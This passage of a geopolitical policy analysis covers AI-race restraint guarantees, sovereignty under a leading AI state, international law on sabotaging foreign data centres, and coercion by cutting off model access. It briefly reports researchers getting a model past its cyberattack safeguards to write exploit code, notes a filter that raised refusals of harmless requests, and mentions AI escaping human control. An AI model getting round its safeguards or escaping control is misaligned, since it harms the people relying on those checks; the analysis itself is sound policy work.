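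Some parts of the checking may be possible sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world in a way both sides could trust. The device wouldn't show whether the work inside followed the rules.

The leader could also restrict its weapons. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up most of the leader's arsenal, and rivals would have to inspect them and check that the leader wasn't building ordinary weapons to replace them. The shields would also need to recognise a real attack. In 1939 Germany staged an attack on one of its own radio stations to justify invading Poland, and a government might fake an attack to unlock its shields. An enemy might also hide a real attack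 so that the shields stayed locked.

A simpler limit would be to design a missile to disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace. The missile would only need to detect its location, which is much easier than establishing who started a war.

"Automatic degradation" would punish a first strike instead of preventing it. For example, if sensors detected an American first strike, they could cut off power to important American military data centres. An enemy would then have a reason to fake an American attack, and the United States could build new systems without this cutoff.

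Patell and Guest cite a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions came back, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. But the procedure was aimed at Iran, and the United States suffered no automatic penalty when it left the deal in 2018. The precedent therefore offers little encouragement to those who hope to bind the strongest party.

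Many of these guarantees also conflict with the plan to end the race. The leader couldn't shut down foreign AI projects with a model that can't attack foreign networks or a weapon that fires only in self-defence. It would need an exception for stopping dangerous AI, and its rivals would have to trust it not to use the exception for anything else. Patell and Guest largely avoid this difficulty because they ask only how a state with a decisive lead could leave others alone.

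### How much reassurance a rival needs

A rival may need much less than a guarantee if it doubts that the United States will gain a decisive lead or would use one to destroy other states. In the earlier example, a rival that was sure of the lead could accept at most a 10 per cent chance of an aggressive leader. If it saw a 50 per cent chance that such a lead was possible and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, it could accept up to a 40 per cent chance of an aggressive leader. If it expected to catch up within a few years, the promise would only have to last until then.

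Modest measures could therefore be worthwhile. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike. Congress would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and end within an afternoon. Presidents can also keep covert operations from most of Congress, in some cases indefinitely.

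Such measures can backfire. If the Pentagon published special rules for AI-derived weapons, Beijing might conclude that the Pentagon expected to have some soon. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, advises a leading state not to oversell the military potential of AGI to a rival that is already worried about it.

RAND's 2026 proposals rely less on promises. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr says there is too little trust between Washington and Beijing for pledges to solve the problem, but thinks they could be a baseline for further steps. For example, the United States could visibly limit its use of new AI capabilities as they arrive. This would give China evidence of American intentions while China could still respond, but it would work only if progress were as gradual as Mazarr expects.

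Most resilience measures of the kind Frelinger and Mueller favour threaten nobody. But as Mueller points out, a state can reassure its rivals by remaining vulnerable to punishment, so it can't make itself as safe and as reassuring as possible at the same time.

Doubt about whether the lead is decisive does the most to make a promise of restraint believable when the lead is small. As the lead became obviously decisive, rivals would need stronger assurances, but the leader would also have more to gain by breaking them.

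### Whether restraint is worth offering

Some Americans will see any reassurance as a needless concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that restraint would serve the United States by making a preventive war less likely, and that the country would give up only the ability to destroy its adversaries. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability when it could have designed them to win a nuclear war.

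This is a good answer when restraint requires little sacrifice, but it weakens as the sacrifice grows. If the chance of a preventive war is only 2 per cent, restraint can reduce it by at most two percentage points, which would hardly justify leaving much of the country's computing power abroad. Patell and Guest also admit that once the United States could bind itself, rivals might press it to accept unreasonable commitments.

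Hendrycks and Khoja think the effort is hopeless because states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Russia, they say, would not be reassured by American promises. They would rather rely on inspections backed by the threat of sabotage. But inspections also require trust in promises, because a state that opened its data centres to inspectors would have to believe that its rivals wouldn't use what they learned to attack it anyway.

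They also treat trust as all or nothing. A rival can decide that war is the greater risk without being certain of American intentions, and a large enough deposit could work even if the rival assumed the worst. Their claim is strongest when one state alone is sure to have superintelligence and a decisive lead. Patell and Guest agree that a believable promise would be difficult to make in that situation, which a plan to end the race by dominance has to create.

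American conduct matters as well. In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in January 2026, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen also argue for "restraint", by which they mean fewer military commitments and more reliance on trade and investment. They don't regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat to the United States. Their policy would make a promise to spare rivals easier to believe, but they contrast it with the overseas raids and threats of land grabs in the first year of President Trump's second term. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments believe actions over words when the two conflict.

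### Whom the promises would protect

A rival can demand assurances because it can threaten to attack. A leader that offered restraint only to avoid a war would have little reason to include most third states, since they can't make that threat. Whether they benefited would depend on the terms of the promise.

| Assurance | Protection for rivals | Protection for third states |
|---|---|---|
| Promise not to undermine nuclear deterrents | Strong, if inspectors could monitor research as well as weapons | Only for states with nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector |
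| Chips held abroad as a deposit | Moderate, unless the leader could seize them back | Only if the terms also forbid attacks on third states. The host would gain influence but become a target |
| Sovereignty rule in model specifications | Weak, because the leader could remove it | Equally weak, but open to every state, because the rule needn't name any |
| Weapons that can only respond to an attack | Strong, if they made up most of the arsenal | Equally strong |
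| Missiles that disable themselves over certain countries | Strong for the countries on the list | None for countries left off it |

Other states have reason to want more than a promise. Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

Other states could get firmer protection from a share in the technology. Aarne and Petrie describe a way to place a leading model on other states' chips so that its owner couldn't withdraw it and its users couldn't copy it. Their main concern is the balance of power among major states, but the same method could give a smaller country a model that no foreign supplier could switch off. Mueller adds that a multinational AI project might reassure China, even if China were left out, if America's partners could moderate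 its behaviour. The partners would then have a say in how America used the system, which few of the other assurances would give them.

Restraint as Patell and Guest define it rules out only threats to a state's survival. A leader could fully keep a promise of restraint and still dictate another country's taxes, alliances and AI laws.

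## What other states would lose in sovereignty

If a foreign government dictated a country's taxes, alliances and AI laws, the country could keep its flag, passports and seat at the United Nations. People would disagree about whether it was still sovereign, partly because sovereignty covers several things that a state can lose separately.

### Four kinds of sovereignty

The American political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, distinguished four kinds of sovereignty.

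- Legal recognition ("international legal sovereignty") means that other states treat a country as independent and able to sign treaties.
- Freedom from outside authority ("Vattelian sovereignty", after an 18th-century jurist) means that no foreign power has a say in how the country governs itself.
- Control at home ("domestic sovereignty") means that the government can make its decisions stick on its own territory.
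- Control of borders ("interdependence sovereignty") means that it can regulate the goods, people, money and data that cross them.

Krasner calls the elements of sovereignty a "basket of goods" that don't have to go together. During the Cold War, the communist states of eastern Europe had embassies and UN votes, but the Soviet Union had imposed their form of government. Taiwan is nearly the reverse, as it governs itself effectively but few countries recognise it. *Recognition: organized hypocrisy once again* (Krasner, 2013) estimates that a quarter to a third of recognised states lack either effective control at home or freedom from outside authority. A country that kept its UN seat but lost the power to make its own decisions would therefore not be unusual.

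How a state loses its freedom also matters. Members of the European Union accept the rulings of a common court because they signed treaties giving it authority, and they can leave, as Britain did. Krasner contrasts such contracts with coercion, where a weaker state faces a threat but can still refuse, and with imposition, where it is too weak to refuse. A decisive lead would allow the leader to impose its terms on almost any state. Even a treaty that a third state signed with the leader would be hard to recognise as a free choice.

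### Three degrees of rule

A leader that could stop every rival AI project might impose only a narrow ban on those projects. It might also inspect and license computing everywhere, or go on to dictate other states' policies in general.

| What the leader does | Legal recognition | Freedom from outside authority | Control at home | Control of borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban | Kept | Lost on one subject | Mostly kept, but without the most capable AI | Mostly kept |
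| Inspection and licensing | Kept | Lost wherever large computers matter | Weaker, because a foreign licence could decide what the state's own agencies may run | Lost for chips and models, and perhaps for much data |
| General control | Kept in form | Lost | Possibly strong, but used to enforce the leader's decisions | Whatever the leader allows |

Most third states have no project that a narrow ban would stop, so they would lose only a future option. That option could still be valuable. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 called the ownership of the Dokdo islands disputed, which contradicted South Korea's official position and encouraged Korean efforts to build national models. A ban with a high threshold would leave room for such models, but a low threshold would leave South Korea dependent on foreign systems for many purposes,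 including defence against attacks by other AIs.

Licensing resembles a 19th-century arrangement in which committees of foreign bondholders regulated some of the finances of indebted Balkan states. Those states kept their governments but lost authority over one function on which many others depended. Under licensing, a country could lose authority over its use of AI even if it owned all its equipment. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring sovereignty by the share of a country's AI computing power and frontier models that comes from its own sources. A state could score 100 per cent on computing power by this measure while a foreign inspector decided what it could run.

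General control need not involve an occupation. The leader could leave the local government in place and tell it what to do, as the Soviet Union did in Czechoslovakia after the invasion of 1968. The leader could also lend that government AI for policing and collecting taxes, so the state might control its own people better than before.

### Why a narrow ban might need inspections

A leader can't stop projects it doesn't know about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines methods for detecting covert projects with restrictions on research. The restrictions would begin with some kinds of machine learning and might expand to other approaches to AI. A leader enforcing its own ban would also have to detect covert projects, but with less help from the governments it was watching.

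The problem would also grow as algorithms improved. Suppose a forbidden training run takes 100,000 chips today, and that number halves every year. The same run would take about 3,000 chips in five years and about 100 in ten. The leader might start by watching a few dozen giant data centres, but it would end up watching universities, hospitals and film studios.

A superintelligence might be able to enforce the narrow ban without inspectors, by monitoring foreign computers remotely. This would be less visible than inspections but probably no less intrusive. To be sure that no government was hiding a project, the leader would need access to government networks too, and it could then read other countries' negotiating positions on trade or fishing rights. A ban enforced this way would give the leader much of what it needed for general control.

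The draft treaty also differs from a leader's ban in how its restrictions might end. The suggested conditions for lifting them include years of success in solving alignment problems and strong controls on misuse. A leader acting alone would decide for itself when the danger had passed, and it would have a reason to keep the ban indefinitely, since lifting it would bring back its competitors.

### Whether an unrestricted race would leave less

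The best argument for accepting a narrow ban is that the alternatives may be worse. More than 180 countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and nearly all of them accept inspections, yet they run most of their own affairs. A ban also wouldn't take away most countries' technological independence, because they don't have it now. The London think tank Chatham House concludes that complete independence in AI is unachievable for most countries, and that even the United States and China can't be fully self-sufficient.

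In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), Amadori and colleagues examine what an AI race between superpowers would mean for middle powers. They assume that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI and that access to the best AI increasingly decides everything else. Under these assumptions, the race ends in one of three ways, all bad for a middle power.

If one superpower wins the AI race, the middle powers keep only as much autonomy as it chooses to leave them. If a superpower that is falling behind attacks the leader, the middle powers have to survive a major war they couldn't prevent. If the AI escapes human control, they go extinct or permanently lose power along with the rest of humanity.

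Middle powers have little influence over which of these happens. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by withholding chips or machinery, but Amadori and colleagues expect the superpowers to replace these supplies within a few years. Nuclear-armed middle powers could threaten to retaliate against a dangerous project, but they would have trouble saying exactly what would trigger retaliation, and carrying it out would probably destroy them as well.

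The remaining strategy is to join one superpower and hope that it wins, which Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". For this to succeed, the patron would have to win the AI race, keep control of its AI, avoid a catastrophic war and then respect its ally's sovereignty. If the patron had an even chance of winning and an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the other conditions in turn, the wager would succeed about 26 per cent of the time.

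*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* also considers what happens if AI stops improving before it can decide a war between superpowers. Middle powers could still lose diplomatic leverage, because American or Chinese companies might automate large parts of their economies.

The model is more pessimistic than the evidence requires, since nuclear deterrence and slow manufacturing might keep even a strong leader from dictating to everyone. But its main point, that middle powers would bear the consequences of a race they could hardly affect, would hold even if much of the rest is doubtful.

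The leader would have to win the race before it could impose a narrow ban, so third states would still face most of the danger of war and loss of control before then. The ban would protect them only from later races. They should prefer a winner that stopped at a narrow ban to one that dictated everything, but that is a poor reason to help anyone try to win, especially if agreed limits are possible.

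A narrow ban could also widen later, for example under a new president. Even if it never did, other governments would know that it could, and would probably avoid annoying the leading state. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that someone with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. By that standard, even the mildest version of a decisive lead would take away a great deal of other states' independence.

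### What international law forbids

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against another state's territory or political independence. This covers ultimatums as well as attacks, because threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. The Security Council can authorise force, but China or Russia could veto that. Without authorisation, a state may use force in another state only in self-defence or with that state's consent.

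Governments have often agreed at the UN that international law applies to cyberspace, and UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security International law* (2026) describes how they then turned to the harder question of how it applies. One unsettled issue, according to The National (2026), is whether an attack through a computer network counts as force. France judges by the effects, according to *National position of France (2019)* from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. It considers a cyberattack that does the same damage as a bomb a use of force, and doesn't rule out that one without physical effects could be too. But the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, on the sabotage of Chinese AI, says the vast majority of cyber operations will probably fall below the threshold for a use of force. Many lawyers think Stuxnet crossed it, though no government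 has said so.

Sabotage that doesn't amount to force may still be unlawful intervention. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated Nicaragua's rights by mining its harbours and by arming and training rebels against its government. The court held that no state may coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. But it didn't find that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua broke this rule. A state leading in AI could therefore probably refuse to sell another country chips or models without breaking the rule.

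In *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a 2022 speech, then British attorney general Suella Braverman argued that a cyber operation could be coercive if it deprived a state of control over its own affairs, even if nobody could say exactly what the state had been made to do. Her examples included shutting down hospital computers and disrupting tax collection.

A leader that attacked a foreign AI project would probably claim self-defence. The UN Charter allows this "if an armed attack occurs", and most governments take that to mean only the gravest uses of force. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* records a minority view that any illegal use of force may be enough, citing the American military's law manual. Many governments also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. France requires the attack to be imminent and certain, and rejects preventive self-defence. The United States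 and Britain interpret imminence more loosely and consider, among other things, whether there will be another chance to act.

A state leading the AI race might argue that stopping a rival's training run was its last chance to defend itself. It would still have to show that an armed attack was coming, and finishing a model isn't an armed attack. In the closest precedent, Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States adopted a broader doctrine of preventive self-defence after the September 2001 attacks, but the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* points out that lawyers contested it.

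Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful steps that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. They must be proportionate and not involve force. They wouldn't help a leader much today, because no treaty forbids training a superintelligence. If a treaty did, a state that hosted a forbidden project would be breaking it, and the leader could lawfully respond by suspending some of its own obligations to that state.

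### Whether sovereignty is a rule in cyberspace

Governments disagree about cyber operations that involve neither force nor coercion. France holds that any cyberattack by another state on its digital systems breaches French sovereignty. Britain denies that international law contains such a rule. Jeremy Wright made this argument in a 2018 speech that Just Security quotes, and Braverman, one of his successors, repeated it. In Britain's view, an operation that doesn't amount to prohibited intervention or force is unlawful only if it breaks another established rule.

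Lawfare, an American legal publication, reports that most states that have taken a position reject Britain's. *Mapping the Position* counts 27 states that have set out their views individually and 55 African Union members that did so jointly. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by international experts, takes a middle course based on whether an operation causes damage, stops equipment working or interferes with the functions of government.

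Both governments have awkward reasons for caution. According to another Lawfare article, the British position directly affects intelligence and offensive cyber operations, which a strict rule would restrict. A third Lawfare article argues that French operations against the encrypted phone network EncroChat and the Retadup malware violated many countries' sovereignty under France's own standard.

This dispute would matter a great deal under a narrow ban. On the British view, a leader could secretly watch data centres around the world without violating sovereignty, as long as it didn't coerce anyone. On the French view, breaking into them would probably be unlawful from the start.

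### A data centre disabled in a third state

Suppose a Chinese company runs a data centre in a country that isn't part of the race, and the United States disables the data centre to stop a training run. The host country is the clearest victim, even though it owns neither the building nor the model. France reasons that a state has sovereignty over the information systems on its territory. China could also bring a claim for the damage to its company, and might argue that the United States had interfered with China's AI policy.

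How serious the violation is depends on what the United States did.

| American action | French view | British view | Strongest response open to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the run remotely and leaves the equipment intact | Breach of sovereignty, but probably not force | Unlawful if coercive, which is debatable | Countermeasures, if the act was unlawful |
| Wrecks the chips remotely | Breach of sovereignty and probably force | Probably unlawful, and possibly force | Countermeasures, or self-defence if the damage is grave enough |
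| Destroys the building with a missile | Force, and probably an armed attack | Force, and probably an armed attack | Necessary and proportionate self-defence |

The quiet operation was arguably coercive, because every country may decide for itself whether to allow AI training on its soil, and the United States took that decision away from the host. The opposing argument is that the host's government carried on as before, and only a foreign company had to change its plans. Braverman's broad definition supports the host's claim of coercion, but none of her examples is much like this case. The host's claim would be far stronger if the same data centre also ran its hospitals or banks.

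The United States couldn't easily blame the host. Under the French position, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful acts, and training a model isn't one. A better defence would be necessity, which can excuse a state that breaks a rule to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. A project that really threatened human extinction would surely qualify as a grave danger. But necessity can't justify a missile strike, and it applies only if the state had no other way to protect that interest. If the United States hadn't first asked the host to shut the project down, the defence would probably fail.

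The host could demand compensation. It could also expel American diplomats, whether or not the operation was unlawful. As a countermeasure, it might suspend a treaty that gives American aircraft landing rights. It would first have to identify who was responsible, which a small country's intelligence services may be unable to do. France thinks that only the injured state may take countermeasures, but Braverman left open the possibility that states could respond together.

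A good legal case might not help the host much. The United States withdrew from the International Court's compulsory jurisdiction during the Nicaragua case, vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment, and never paid compensation. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, after a government friendlier to Washington came to power. A state with a decisive lead would have even less to fear from a court.

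### Data centres in the 2026 Iran war

Iran's drone strikes in March 2026 showed what an open attack on data centres can do to the countries that host them. Amazon has confirmed the damage. Six months later, it could not restart several of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers lost their data permanently. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran also claimed in July to have hit the hub with cruise missiles, but this is only Iran's account.

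These were commercial cloud sites, and there is no good evidence that Iran was trying to stop a training run. The harm spread beyond Amazon to some banks in the Emirates, which reported outages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). During a war, a data centre can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it brings a definite military advantage. The attacker must also weigh the harm to civilians. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* adds that staff could lose their protection if they took a direct part in hostilities, and it is unclear whether running a data centre for both civilian and military users would count.

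Hosting data centres could also make it harder for a Gulf state to stay neutral in a war. Under the law of neutrality, neither warring side may fight on neutral territory, and the neutral state must not let either side use its territory as a base. The Emirates and Bahrain both host American forces, which complicates any claim to neutrality. The Hague rules of 1907 let a neutral state leave its telegraph cables open to both sides if it treats them alike. Even if the same rule applied to data centres, a Gulf state would struggle to satisfy it, because American export rules restrict who may use the chips.

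## Coercion short of war

A leading state could make other governments obey it without firing a missile or breaking into a foreign data centre, by threatening to stop supplying something they depend on. Such a threat doesn't require a decisive lead. In June 2026, America's allies found out how quickly Washington could cut them off from AI models.

### The means of pressure

A state can withhold models, cloud services or chips. A company can switch off a hosted model within minutes. Losing a cloud service may hurt more, because the supplier's computers often hold the customer's own records. A chip embargo takes effect slowly, because chips already delivered keep working for years. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have sorted countries into three tiers of access to AI chips. About 18 close allies could have bought freely, while most other countries, including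 NATO members such as Poland, would have faced caps. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May, just before companies had to start complying.

A state can also threaten to disrupt another country's computers. In 2007 attackers, many of them in Russia, flooded the websites of Estonia's banks, newspapers and ministries after the government moved a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn. The Russian government denied responsibility, and Estonia did not move the memorial back. *Cyber Strategy* (2018), by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, found that only about 6 per cent of the cyber operations between rival states that it examined led to a concession. Many of those operations were espionage, which isn't meant to win concessions, so the figure probably understates what a serious threat could achieve.

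Influence operations change what a country's voters or officials believe. Strictly speaking, they are coercion only if they involve a threat, for example to publish stolen documents. But a state whose companies supply models that people abroad use every day might make them answer political questions slightly differently in one country before an election, and people there would struggle to prove it.

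Economic weight is the oldest of these means. In January 2025 Colombia turned back two American military planes carrying deported migrants. President Trump threatened tariffs of 25 per cent, rising to 50 per cent within a week, and Colombia gave way the same day. China had less success with Australia. After Australia called in 2020 for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods, but Australia didn't back down, and China had lifted most of the restrictions by 2024. The outcomes differed in large part because Colombia sold more than a quarter of its exports to the United States and couldn't replace that market quickly, whereas Australia found other buyers for much of its coal and barley.

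### Weaponised interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how ordinary commercial networks give some states power over others. Networks tend to grow around hubs. If most banks send their payment messages through one service, a new bank will join it too, and soon no bank can do without it. A state that controls the hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", after a design for a prison whose guards could see every inmate. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

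Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between the world's banks. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil.

A hub is of little use to a state that can't give orders to the company running it. Farrell and Newman argue that the state also needs suitable laws and institutions, which is why some countries with important hubs have hardly used them. The United States has legal authority over all three leading AI companies, but until 2026 it had no established way to decide which foreigners could use their models.

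AI could give a hub state an unusually detailed view of what people in other countries are doing. People tell a model about contracts, computer code and illnesses that they would not put in a payment message. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company keeps data from customers' use of its Fable model for 30 days to detect attempts to get around the safeguards. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that an American company holds records its government might demand. There is no public evidence that Washington has used these records to watch allied governments.

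A state that uses a hub as a weapon gives everyone else a reason to stop using the hub. Russia and China have built their own payment-messaging systems, although these are much smaller than SWIFT. Just Security argues that the chokepoint approach suited a period of unquestioned American technological leadership that is now ending.

Whether that is true of AI depends on how good the alternatives are. Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) calls the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap ones the "frontier premium". If progress is fast and the gap is large, the result is a "Chokepoint World", in which the United States has the incentive and the ability to restrict access to the best systems. Today a country that lost access to American models could switch to Chinese ones, which are about seven months behind. Those would be good enough for most offices,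 but a bank defending itself against attackers who still had the newer models would be at greater risk.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. By early June the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Canada's government also gained access that month, as Rieger (2026) reports in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*. Anthropic also offered the European Union access after weeks of negotiations.

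On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

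On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than chips.

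Lutnick's stated reason for the order was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic thought the Amazon findings didn't justify the order. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration attack, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If so, the order withheld a capability that foreign spies could easily get elsewhere.

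The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat showing technology to a foreigner as exporting it. But when a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server, the model itself does not leave the country. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

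Some observers thought the administration issued the order to punish Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on the company or "extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as dangerous.

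The government also put pressure on OpenAI. On 25 June, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch, the first time the government had done this to an American AI company. The next day OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies, all in the United States. It probably complied without being ordered to because it had just seen what an order could do. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners who need them".

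Washington relaxed the controls on Anthropic in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees. The list had about 100 organisations, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

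Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had to accept three conditions. It would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time but refused harmless requests more often.

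### How allies reacted

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, a few days after the order. Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). President Macron said France wouldn't buy models from companies if "you can just flip the switch" overnight. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, called for broad and inclusive access. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch".

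Europe's small share of the world's AI infrastructure, which the German economist Clemens Fuest put at less than 5 per cent, already showed its dependence. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that Anthropic had invited the EU's cybersecurity agency to join Glasswing, then told the agency it would no longer get access. Two companies in the programme, Cisco and Dragos, still had the older Mythos Preview.

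G7 leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the best American models, and raised the idea with Lutnick, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. This might protect an ally from another sudden cut-off, but only while its government remained trusted, and Washington would presumably decide which governments qualified.

Although the allies were angry, they mostly moved closer to the United States. In the last week of June, while the restrictions were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that an EU spokesman welcomed more talks about Mythos but said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Nobody had publicly asked the EU to make concessions on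 its laws in return for access, but the spokesman evidently thought such a request was possible.

### Why it was not coercion of allies

Coercion requires a demand, and Washington demanded nothing of its allies. Britain couldn't have regained access to Fable 5 by changing a tax or sending troops somewhere. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the order also affected Americans, even the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, which was using the latest Mythos. The published conditions for lifting the order concerned Anthropic's safeguards and its cooperation with the government. Judging by its stated grounds, the government was trying to control a dangerous product and was willing to let allies suffer for it. If the government coerced anyone, it was Anthropic, which gave Washington a larger role in its future releases.

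A clearer case of coercion came in March 2025, when the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and suspended its access to some commercial satellite images. American officials wanted Ukraine to commit to peace talks. They resumed sharing intelligence within about a week, once Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

Axios interprets the June order as part of a shift towards using AI models, chips and infrastructure to extend American influence over allies. The refusal to exempt Britain and the American-only list of 26 June fit that view. But officials worried about a leak would probably have done the same, especially since they had no system for checking foreign users. Indifference to allies explains the evidence at least as well as a plan to pressure them does.

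The episode is much better evidence of capacity. With one letter, a minister cut off every foreign government and company from two of the world's best models within hours, without a vote in Congress or a prior court ruling. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a quiet shift of decisions about who may use such models from open politics to national security officials. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the administration still hadn't published its framework for new models, so it was unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

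Even so, the cut-off did little damage. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so hardly anyone relied on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. A country whose public services had depended on one model for years would lose much more. The first order also made a poor threat, because Washington couldn't cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans. The approved list partly solved that problem within two weeks. With a list, a government can admit one country and leave out its neighbour, or remove a name when a dispute begins.

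### When a target gives in

A government that receives a threat has to compare what it would lose by giving in with what it could expect to lose by refusing. Let x be the loss from meeting the demand, p the chance that the other state carries out the threat, and L the loss if it does. The government gives in if x is less than pL. If it would lose 2 by meeting the demand and refusing carries a 50 per cent risk of losing 10, its expected loss from refusing is 5, so it gives in.

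But giving in may attract more demands. Suppose the target expects to lose another 4 to those demands, and thinks it could prevent them by refusing now. It then expects to lose 6 in total by giving in and 5 by refusing, so it refuses.

The political scientist Todd Sechser uses this reasoning in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) to explain why weak states so often defy strong ones. A strong state can inflict more damage, but it can also return more easily with another demand, so the target has more reason to show that it will resist. The strong state could ask for less or offer compensation. In the example, it would succeed by cutting the demand to less than 1 or paying the target more than 1. But it doesn't know how much the target fears later demands, and because it has less to lose from a fight, it is more willing to ask for too much and risk a refusal.

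Finland faced this choice in October 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded land near Leningrad and a naval base, and offered a larger but less valuable area in return. Finland had under 4 million people and the Soviet Union about 170 million. Finland refused and fought for three and a half months. It lost about a tenth of its territory, more than the Soviet Union had first demanded, but kept its independence. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer.

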